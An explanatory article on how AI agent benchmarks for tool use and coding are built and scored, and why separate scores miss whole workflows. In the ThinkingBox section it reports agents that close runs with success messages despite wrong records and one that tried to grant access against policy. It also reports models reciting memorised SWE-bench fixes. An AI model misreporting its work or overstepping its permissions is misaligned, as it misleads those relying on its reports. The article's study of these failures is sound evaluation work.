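# How AI agents are tested on tool use, coding and embodied tasks separately, and what this misses about whole workflows

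## What an agent benchmark is and what a workflow asks for

In current research, an AI agent is a large language model that repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. The action may be a command on a computer, a tap on a phone screen or a movement of a robot's arm. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. Developers use benchmark scores to compare models, and buyers use them to guess whether an agent could take over a piece of work.

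Most agent benchmarks test a single ability, such as calling software tools correctly, writing working code, or acting through a robot or simulated body. Jobs usually require a combination of abilities. Paying a supplier's invoice, for example, can involve reading a scanned document, finding the matching order, applying a company rule and asking a colleague about a discrepancy, and a mistake at any step can spoil the payment. Whether high scores on separate abilities predict success on the whole job depends on what each score measures.

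### One task from instruction to verdict

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) is a benchmark of 116 everyday tasks on an emulated Android phone. One task consists of the instruction "Send a text message to {phone_number} with message: {message}" and a condition for success. A program fills in a random number and text before each run, so an agent cannot pass by replaying memorised taps.

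The environment is the system on which the agent acts, in this case a software copy of a Pixel 6 phone with working apps. Before every attempt, the program sets the phone's clock to 15:34 on October 15, 2023 and puts the apps into a known state, so that every agent starts from the same point. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, a survey by Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), sorts agent benchmarks by environment into those set in code, on the web, in operating systems, on phones, in science and in games.

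The tools are the actions the agent can take. On the emulated phone, it receives a screenshot and a structured list of the elements on the screen, and it can tap, swipe, type, or press the home and back buttons. It can also call a few ready-made functions, one of which sends a text directly.

A language model only produces text, so software called the harness (some papers say "scaffold") carries out its choices. The harness gives the model tools, passes back results and manages its files and memory. In the text-message task, the harness passes the screenshot to the model, receives an instruction to tap a certain point, performs the tap and returns the next screenshot. The agent might open the messaging app, enter the number, type the text, press send and report that it has finished.

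A verifier, which can be a program, a person or another model, decides whether the run succeeded, whatever the agent announces. For a task that involves sending a text message, AndroidWorld's verifier is a short function that searches the phone's message database for a message with the right number and text, however the agent sent it. The benchmark's score is the average verdict over all tasks. On AndroidWorld in 2024, the best agent scored 30.6% and people scored 80.0%. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a system that scores 100%.

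Verifiers can fail correct work and pass faulty work. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a kind of faulty task found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place, so a correct script can fail. Verifiers often pass faulty work when procedure matters. A customer-service agent may skip a disclosure that the law requires and still leave the right final record in the database, and a verifier that checks only the record will pass it. Benchmark designers must also decide whether to give partial credit. Another AndroidWorld task asks the agent to write a note and then text its contents to someone. Its verifier averages the two checks, so an agent that writes the note but sends nothing earns half a point, even though the recipient gets no message.

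Because the harness controls what the model sees and can do, a score belongs to the pair of model and harness. How much the harness contributes is in dispute. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Pro inside a standardized harness and 55.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that such comparisons usually lack, a rerun of the same setup. Across seven models and three harnesses, changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as a rerun did, a median of 13% of tasks on the hardest set. Some pairings showed larger effects, but in different directions. The harness OpenCode trailed both of its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026),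 which analyzes many benchmarks, puts the range of model effects at 5.2 times the range of harness effects. These results suggest that the model usually matters more, but a gap of a few points between two agents that ran once each in different harnesses is still weak evidence about their models.

### Abilities, workflows and the length of a task

Tool use means choosing the right function or service and giving it the right values. Coding means writing or changing programs so that they run correctly. Embodied interaction means perceiving and acting in a physical or simulated space through a robot or a simulated body. A single-ability benchmark has tasks, tools and scoring that all centre on one such ability. The text-message task is closest to tool use, since the phone is software that the agent operates.

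An integrated workflow is work that needs several abilities in a dependent order, meaning that later steps use the results of earlier ones or have to wait for them. The agent must also find what it needs and follow the rules that apply. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a correct financial forecast that cannot take effect because a manager has not approved it. The paper separately considers what it calls openness, the extent to which an agent must discover the relevant files, rules and permissions while it works instead of receiving them with the request.

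A long task does not necessarily integrate different abilities. An agent may spend ten hours repairing a large code repository, and nearly all of that time may go on reading code, changing it and running tests. Liu and Han's results suggest that an agent can do much of this work with a single ability. Their hardest set has 45 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection drawn from real open-source projects, with difficulty labels of one to four hours or more. One of their harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 tasks with it, compared with 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode, which both add special tools for searching and editing files.

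A refund can take only ten minutes and still need several kinds of competence. Anthropic sketches a test in which an agent must verify a customer's identity, consult the refund policy, issue a refund within a set limit, confirm it and close the ticket, all within ten turns. The agent has to understand an annoyed person, apply a written rule to the case, operate the payment system and explain the result. Each step depends on the one before, so a refund sent before the identity check is wrong even if the customer turns out to be genuine. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) treats duration as a separate variable when it measures reliability, and Xu and colleagues distinguish the length of a run from the time for which an agent remains responsible. For example, an agent may be responsible for keeping a service running for a quarter but need to work on it for only a few minutes each week.

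### How people assemble working automations

To study workflows that people build for themselves, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) collected 6,003 public templates from n8n, a platform on which users connect apps and services in a visual editor, for *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*. Every template contains a language model. Writing text is the model's main task in 31% of them, extracting information in 18%, and multi-step planning and execution in 17%. Code generation, translation and content moderation together make up less than 2.1%.

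Only 23% of the templates run in a straight line. Most of the others branch and merge, loop back, or consist of several separate pieces. The model is usually in the middle. In the most common arrangement, which accounts for 27% of cases, there is a step of ordinary program logic immediately before the model and another immediately after it.

One template handles invoices. Someone uploads a file to Slack, and the workflow checks whether it is an image or a document, converts it to text with character recognition, and passes the text to a Claude model that picks out the vendor and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the answer's formatting, sets aside duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records in a database. If the case is ambiguous, the workflow posts a message and waits for a person to approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid, or archive it. These checks catch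 malformed and repeated entries but, as Tang and colleagues note, do not establish that the extracted amount matches the invoice.

Only about 30% of the templates contain any of the platform's error handling, and the researchers could trace that handling back to the model's output in only 11%. In 2.78%, a person must give approval before the model can trigger an outside action. In 27%, the model's output reaches an outside service, such as email or a database, with no check that the researchers could detect.

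These figures cover only designs that people chose to publish, many of them tutorials or demonstrations, and they do not show how often the designs fail in use. A human author has also already done much of the integration in these workflows. The author of the invoice template decided which database to consult, what order to work in, and when to call a person. An agent given the same job as a one-line request has to make those decisions itself, and a test of invoice extraction alone does not measure whether it can.

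### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so researchers repeat each task and summarise the results in one of three ways. The pass rate is the average share of runs that succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k independent runs succeeds. Pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several fixes and keep the one that passes the tests. A bank's agent gets only one attempt with each customer, so pass^k suits it better.

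The share of tasks an agent completes at least once can be much higher than the share it completes every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, reports three runs per task for the model GLM-5.3-Flash. In one group of 48 tasks, the model succeeded at least once on 26 (54.2%) and all three times on 15 (31.2%).

Researchers often run a task n times and estimate pass^k for a smaller k. If c of the n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Suppose an agent succeeds in three runs out of four. Three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. No pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the formulas hold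 only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones. For example, if an agent issues a refund on its first run, that refund must not still be there on its second.

Two agents with the same pass rate can differ a great deal in pass^k, and so in how often they would fail a regular customer. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half also has a 90% pass rate, but its pass^8 is about 58%. The reliable half contributes 50 points for any k, and the other half contributes about 8 (half of 0.8^8). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when the chance of success varies across tasks, pass^k is at least as high as the pass rate raised to the power k.

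### Why separate scores do not fix a combined score

A similar gap appears when an agent must succeed at several abilities in one task, instead of at the same task several times. Suppose an agent scores 90% on tool use, 90% on coding and 90% on embodied interaction, and is given 100 tasks that each need all three. Each ability then fails on 10 tasks. If all three fail on the same 10, the agent completes 90 tasks. If they fail on entirely different tasks, it completes 70. If the failures are independent, it completes 72.9 on average (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%). The three scores are consistent with any completion rate from 70% to 90%.

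The combined success rate can be no higher than the lowest of the separate rates, and no lower than 100% minus the sum of the separate failure rates (or zero, if that is negative). Five abilities at 90% each allow anything from 50% to 90%, and three at 60% each allow anything from zero to 60%. The usual shortcut is to multiply the scores together, which relies on the untested assumption that success on each ability is independent of success on the others. Hard tasks may well be hard for every ability, which would put the true rate above the product.

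Even this range holds only if each 90% is the ability's success rate inside the combined tasks, which benchmark scores don't measure. Xu and colleagues observe that tests such as the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard give the agent an explicit set of tools, so they test whether it can use tools correctly but not whether it can find them. Coding tests likewise start from the right repository. In the invoice workflow, the extraction step would have to work from the character recognition output, which may contain errors if the receipt was crumpled. An ability that succeeds 90% of the time on clean inputs may succeed much less often on the output of an earlier step, and then the combined rate can drop below 70%. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) collects similar findings, including that models can recognise that they need a tool and then fail to call it.

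The ceiling can also be wrong, though probably less often. An agent with a command line may write a script to avoid a tool call it would have gotten wrong, or notice a bad result and repeat the step. A single-ability test would have recorded a failure in either case. Averaging the scores does not help. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) points out that tool-use benchmarks differ in what they supply and what they count as success, so an average over them depends on the mixture of tasks and is not the probability of any particular outcome.

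Single-ability tests became the norm for practical reasons. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps agent benchmarks onto occupations and attributes the field's concentration on programming to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark builders favour work with clear instructions and easily verified results. Anthropic describes grading by program as fast, cheap, objective and easy to reproduce. A failure in a narrow test is also easier to explain, since it could have started in fewer places. *DuMateBench* (2026) argues that real requests need several capabilities within one workflow, and that existing benchmarks rarely combine them. A test that does combine them is harder to build. A benchmark version of the invoice job would need a company's worth of files, a simulated colleague who answers questions, and a way to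 grade the agent's messages, and each of these can introduce errors into the score.

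## Tool use: the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, τ-bench and ThinkingBox

A language model uses a tool by writing a function call, which is text that names a function and gives values for its parameters. A benchmark can grade the call itself, or it can let the agent continue and grade what its calls changed. Designers of tool-use benchmarks have been moving towards grading the changes, and their tests have come to cover more of a job.

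### One call against an answer key

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began by testing the function call that a model writes as text. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines functions and requests from experts with others that users contributed, in several programming languages. Each item gives the model a request and descriptions of one or more functions.

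Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, which documents a simplified version of the benchmark, includes an item about a loaded die. The user says the die comes up six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one function available, calc_binomial_probability, with three required parameters: n (number of trials), k (number of successes) and p (probability of success). The accepted call is calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6).

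For this item, the benchmark runs the model's call and compares the result with that of the accepted call, which is about 0.0013. If a model confused the face of the die with the number of successes and wrote k=6, the function would run without an error and return about 0.0049. That result would look just as believable to a user, but the item would fail because it doesn't match the expected value.

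Other items need no execution. A program parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function name, parameter names and values, and checks each part against a reference that can list several acceptable values. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this method tolerates differences in formatting and argument order but is strict about types. The die call would therefore pass with its arguments reordered, but fail on its value with k=6 and on its type if the model put 0.6 in quotation marks. When a request needs several calls, they pass or fail together. They can come in any order, but their number must be right, according to the summary of the rules in *UniACE* (2026).

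On some items, the right answer is to call no function. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a model that was given the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas." and a function named lawsuit_search, and wrongly called it. Three small models in the paper's comparison made this kind of mistake on 6, 11 and 17 of 240 such items. In every case, the function's name or parameters shared words with the request.

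Later versions of the leaderboard also test what function calls do to a simulated system, such as a set of files. The third version has 3,951 single-turn items and 1,000 multi-turn ones, according to *LoopTool* (2025). In the multi-turn items, the verifier compares the system's state with the expected state after every turn. The documentation of the evaluation library EvalScope lists some multi-turn items that leave out a parameter or function the agent needs, and others that hide it in a long context. The fourth version added web search and the use of a memory store. Patil and colleagues found that the best models did very well on single calls but still struggled with memory, decisions that depend on earlier results and long chains of reasoning.

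The answer key is harder to write for a conversation than for a single call, because there are more ways to be right. *Forethought* (2026) reports that three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing runs that had failed the multi-turn scoring in the leaderboard's fourth version. Some of these runs had reached the correct state by another route, failed only on surface formatting, or performed a setup step that the reference had omitted. The review shows that scoring errors exist but gives little indication of how common they are, because the paper does not report their frequency and was testing its own system.

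### A customer, a policy and a database

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, places the agent in a small simulated business. A second language model plays a customer who contacts support. The agent receives the customer's messages, a policy that governs what it may do, and tools that read and change the company's database. It has to find out what the customer wants, check the request against the policy and make the right change.

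For each task, τ-bench's designers wrote a correct sequence of tool calls. An agent passes if its conversation leaves the database in the same state as that sequence does, even if the agent made different calls. The successor, τ²-bench, has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, so both the customer and the agent can act on the same system.

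Several of the original τ-bench tasks had wrong targets, so agents that acted correctly failed them. A corrected edition, τ-bench Verified, repaired dozens of tasks. In the airline set, 8 of the 50 tasks needed a different reference action or a substantially rewritten instruction. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the corrected tasks and found that scores had quickly approached the maximum from one model generation to the next. With Gemini 3 Flash simulating the customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 35% of the telecom tasks and Gemini 3 Flash completed 90%.

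On retail, GPT-5.2 reached 92%. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, Gemini 3 Flash reached 94% on telecom. The airline set leaves more room for improvement, with a best score of 82%, and models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 were still well below the maximum on retail. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, so there is probably less room for improvement now.

Keren and colleagues suspected that the high scores also reflected a narrow choice of tasks. An author who writes a scenario first and works out the tool calls afterwards tends to return to the same few combinations. Their method, TASTE, starts from the tool calls. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tools, choosing each tool by looking at the two before it, and a language model judges whether a realistic request could require the whole sequence. The sampler keeps one table of counts for plausible sequences and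 another for implausible ones, and picks the next tool t with probability

P(t | context) ∝ (S⁺(t | context) / S⁻(t | context)^λ)^T

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the smoothed frequencies of t after that context in the two tables, λ sets the weight of the negative evidence, and T is an exponent that decays during training. A pattern such as modifying a reservation after cancelling it soon becomes rare, because it keeps turning up in the implausible table. After training, 86.7% of sampled airline sequences passed the plausibility check, compared with 6.7% when the tools were random.

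TASTE groups 2,000 candidate sequences per domain by similarity and takes one from each group. A language model then writes a customer, a request and database records around the sequence. Another agent has to solve the task, with the help of a scrambled and partly blanked copy of the correct calls, to show that it is solvable. Finally, TASTE makes the task harder by making the customer vague or uncooperative, or having them give wrong information, and by adding decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. The resulting benchmark, τ^c-Bench, has as many tasks in each domain as τ²-bench and cost $725 to generate.

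The scores below are pass rates on τ²-bench followed by pass rates on τ^c-Bench, with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer throughout.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |
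| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% → 21% | 79% → 36% | 35% → 27% |
| Qwen-32B | 50% → 13% | 48% → 27% | 40% → 38% |

On new tasks in the same three domains as τ²-bench, with the same tools, Gemini 3 Flash lost between 39% and 53% of its score, depending on the domain, and fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all three. Such a large change in ranking is good evidence that τ²-bench no longer separates strong agents well.

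The evidence that unfamiliar tool sequences caused the drop is weaker. The share of distinct tool combinations did rise by up to 111% in the new tasks. But Keren and colleagues compared tasks before and after the hardening step and found that this step alone cut success on airline and retail tasks by 36% to 55%. Gemini 3 Flash's total drop in those two domains was 53% and 50%, so vague customers and decoy records may account for most of the drop. The sequences still have some effect, since agents did 30% worse on the longer half of the tasks and 43% worse on the half with more calls that change data.

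The model that plays the customer also affects the score, even on the original tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 92% of the retail tasks when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer and 69% when another copy of GPT-5.2 did. On telecom, DeepSeek 3.1 did better with GPT-5.2 as the customer, completing 80% of the tasks compared with 53% with Gemini 3 Flash. These differences are too large to be chance on 114 tasks, so τ²-bench scores from studies that used different simulated customers are hard to compare.

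### Doing it once and doing it every time

Microsoft's ThinkingBox also has a customer, a policy and a database, but it checks everything the agent leaves behind. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote 507 tasks for five fictional companies: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, an online bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. They based the tasks on confidential support cases from real companies and replaced all the records with invented ones.

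Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel task in which a simulated guest writes, "I have a booking coming up and would like a quiet room." The booking lists no special requests, and a support ticket is open. The guest knows the booking reference and wants to be away from lifts and ice machines, but says so only if the agent asks. To succeed, the agent must get these details, find the booking, add the preference, close the ticket with the correct resolution and tell the guest that a quiet room is subject to availability.

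When the conversation ends, a program compares the complete set of records with the expected one. A missing preference, a duplicate ticket or a change to somebody else's booking fails the task. The order of the tool calls doesn't affect the result. In 30 of the 507 tasks, including this one, a judge model also answers a narrow question about the final message, here whether it mentions availability. Each check returns 1 or 0 and the verdict is their product, so failing any check fails the task.

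Li and colleagues ran 18 models on every task 20 times, with fresh records each time. The table shows seven of the strongest.

| Model | Pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 449 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
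| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks and every time on 13%. GPT-6 Astra has almost the same pass rate, but it either always passed or always failed on 378 of the 507 tasks, compared with 99 for Kimi K3. A company that used GPT-6 Astra could learn which requests it handles and send the rest to staff. That would be harder with Kimi K3, which passed on some attempts and failed on others for most tasks. Retries would help Kimi K3 more, but only if someone could recognise a failed attempt and undo its changes before the next one.

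GPT-5.4 has two published figures for pass^20, the share of tasks on which all 20 runs succeed. Microsoft's post gives 25.3%, or 128 of 507 tasks. Li and colleagues give 30.6%, because they raise each task's observed pass rate to the twentieth power and average the results. A task that succeeded in 19 of 20 runs therefore adds 0.95^20, or about 0.36, to their total but nothing to Microsoft's.

Success also depended heavily on the company. Averaged over 14 models, the pass rate was 58.8% in retail and 33.2% in car insurance, although tasks in both need between four and five actions on average. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of its retail runs and 8.3% of its insurance runs. Li and colleagues suggest that models have had more exposure to ordinary online shopping than to the other businesses. The retail policy is also by far the shortest of the five, at 945 words against 2,471 for insurance, and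 their data cannot separate the effect of policy length from that of exposure.

In about 80% of failed runs, the agent met a tool error, a refused action or a search that turned up nothing useful, and did not recover. In one case, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal application wants permission to edit. The policy tells the agent to file a new access request when the current and requested levels differ. The agent instead tried to grant the access directly, the tool refused because the employee already had access to the application, and the agent never recovered. The category is broad and takes precedence when a run fits several, so it also covers runs with a wrong final change.

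Li and colleagues re-examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent finished cleanly with a closing message. In 67%, it had also made at least one call that changes data, and its last tool response contained no error. A verifier that relied only on these signs would have passed those runs. Comparison with the expected records showed a wrong value in 78% of the failed runs and an unwanted extra change in 43%.

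The benchmark also has limitations. In the 477 tasks with no question about the final message, an agent can make the right change, tell the customer something false about it and still pass. The customer, always played by GPT-5.4-mini, never changes its goal or loses patience, and it sometimes makes things up. Two judge models reviewed 19,390 of its messages and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers upheld only about half of a sample of those flags. The flagged share was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 10.4% in conversations with GPT-5.4, so the customer may have caused some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency. The hosted models also ran at medium reasoning effort, where that setting existed, and more effort might have raised their scores.

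### The cost of getting there

Two agents can leave identical records after very different amounts of work. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built TAE-Bench to measure the difference in work. Its 191 tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In an expense audit, for example, the agent must connect the amount in a spreadsheet with the amount on a photographed receipt and a reimbursement rule in a policy document.

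Several people solved each task independently, and the designers merged their solutions into an evidence graph. Its nodes, about 62 per task on average, are the facts, intermediate results and states that a solution may need, and its links show which nodes support others. A program checks each tool call against the graph. A call is effective if it is the first to establish a node, or if a later call uses its output to establish a new one. The effective interaction rate is the number of effective calls divided by the number of all calls except the final submission. The graph allows different methods, so an agent may read the receipt total directly from the photograph, run character recognition or write a script.

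Liu and colleagues show two correct runs of one task, in which GPT-6.1 Sol took three steps and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 15. Only two steps in each run brought new evidence. Across 27 models, the more capable versions from a given company usually made fewer calls and did less work that matched nothing in the graph, but they did not consistently do more work per call. The number of times a model stopped to read results and write again predicted its token use better than the number of calls did. ThinkingBox's records suggest this is because the model receives the accumulated conversation and tool descriptions again on each turn, which came to between 12,000 and 41,000 tokens per turn for most models.

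Checking its work may make an agent more reliable but lower its effective interaction rate. An agent that reads a blurry receipt a second time with a different tool gains no new credit, because the fact is already established. Yet Microsoft concluded from the ThinkingBox failures that agents should verify the state of the records before they report success. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a finite graph can miss useful exploration, and they treat its matches as operational judgments. The rate is most informative for comparing successful runs, where it can reveal aimless repetition, but training an agent to maximize it could teach the agent to skip its checks.

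### What the agent does not have to find

Even the most workflow-like of these benchmarks don't test whether an agent can find the tools it needs. BFCL supplies the function descriptions with the request. A ThinkingBox agent has between 27 and 38 tools, all belonging to the company in the task, and reviewers made sure that they suffice. TAE-Bench supplies the same 27 tools for every task, and its designers also made sure that no others are needed. An employee's computer has many more programs, most of them irrelevant to any one request, and agents score lower on τ²-bench tasks when General AgentBench adds other tools to the list.

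The domain is also fixed in advance, so an agent on the insurance tasks never has to work out that a request concerns insurance, or that half of it belongs to another department. A model can therefore learn the setting. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 other tasks in the ThinkingBox sandbox, and its pass rate on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above that of GPT-6 Astra. The gain is real, but it was measured in a kind of environment that the model had practised in.

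ThinkingBox also supplies the policy with each task, and every task has a single correct final state. Li and colleagues revised or dropped any case in which the policy supported conflicting outcomes. This makes automatic grading possible, but it also means that the agent never meets two contradictory rules or an outdated version of the policy beside the current one, and never has to ask a colleague which applies.

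## Code generation: from HumanEval to SWE-bench and FrontierCode

Coding benchmarks, like tool-use benchmarks, have moved from single answers towards changes in a larger system. In 2021 the standard test was to write one function. By 2023 it was to repair a real project, and since June 2026 the company Cognition has graded whether a project's maintainers would accept the repair. Code is easier to grade than a conversation because a program can run it and check the result, but the checks have turned out to contain many mistakes.

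### From one function to a patch

HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 short Python problems. Each gives a function's name, its parameters and a description of what it should return, and the model writes the rest. Unit tests check the function by calling it with chosen inputs and comparing the results with known answers. One problem asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model might write a function that compares only neighbouring numbers. That function would be right about the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 with a threshold of 0.5, but wrong about 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 with a threshold of 0.95, because 5.9 and 5.0 are within the threshold but are not neighbours. Tests that included only the first list would pass the faulty function.

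*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) describes HumanEval as a static, single-step benchmark. The model writes its answer without exploring a project or reacting to error messages, so HumanEval does not test agents, meaning models that act in a loop.

SWE-bench (2023) tests whether an agent can repair existing software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site that hosts the code of many open-source projects. Each task is based on an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) that a programmer later resolved. The agent receives the issue text and the project's code from before the repair, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the files. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of them, so more than a third of the score depends on one project.

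In one Django issue, the rule for valid usernames accepted names that ended with a line break. The rule was a text pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The human programmer replaced the dollar sign with a symbol that matches only at the very end of the text, and did so in two places because Django has separate rules for ASCII and Unicode usernames.

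SWE-bench checks a patch with tests that the agent never sees. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. For the Django issue, such a test would submit "alice" followed by a line break and check that Django rejects it. Regression tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, so one might submit a plain "alice" and check that Django accepts it. A patch that rejected every username would pass the fail-to-pass test but fail the regression test. The agent succeeds only if every test passes. However, if the tests covered only the ASCII rule, a patch that left the Unicode rule broken would also succeed.

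SWE-bench variants include SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked; SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider range of projects; and *Multi-SWE-bench*, for which Stanford AIMS Lab's entry lists 2,078 tasks in eight programming languages.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many of the original tasks had vague instructions or unfair tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers then reported their scores on it in most major model launches. OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting the score, and advised other developers to stop too.

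The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

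In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the human solution that the instructions did not specify. In one, the issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before its behavior is tested. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the instructions left out. For example, a programmer had fixed three faults in one function of the mathematics library SymPy, and the tests check all three, but SWE-bench's instructions describe only one. The other seven tasks had assorted flaws.

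The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. An agent that passed every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so it doesn't measure the flaw rate of the other 362.

Some models nevertheless passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. On one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the issue did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned this from public material.

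OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix to the username rule, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had the correct answers and could have leaked them, a judge model checked the worst cases for leaks. The recitations show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI also reports that models did better on tasks they had seen, but does not estimate how many points this added to their scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

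### The same faults elsewhere

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined them, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

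If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the sound ones. Weak tests would explain part of this. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which a model can pass with an incomplete fix. SWE-bench Pro therefore rejects some good patches and accepts some bad ones, and the net effect on any one model's score is unknown.

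Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score would show whether a model keeps its lead when the 82 flawed tasks are removed.

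Benchmarks outside coding have similar faults. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 checks based on 17 agent benchmarks used at leading AI companies. Its creators applied it to ten popular benchmarks, and *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, summarises the results. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven had verifiers whose verdicts did not reliably indicate success, and eight did not disclose known problems.

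An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the database check gives the same result for an agent that correctly refuses a request as for one that never considered it. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey that takes 63 minutes. OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, scored agents 28 percentage points too low because it relied partly on websites that had since changed. Adding further tests to SWE-bench changed the rank of 41% of the agents on its Lite leaderboard and 24% of those on its Verified leaderboard.

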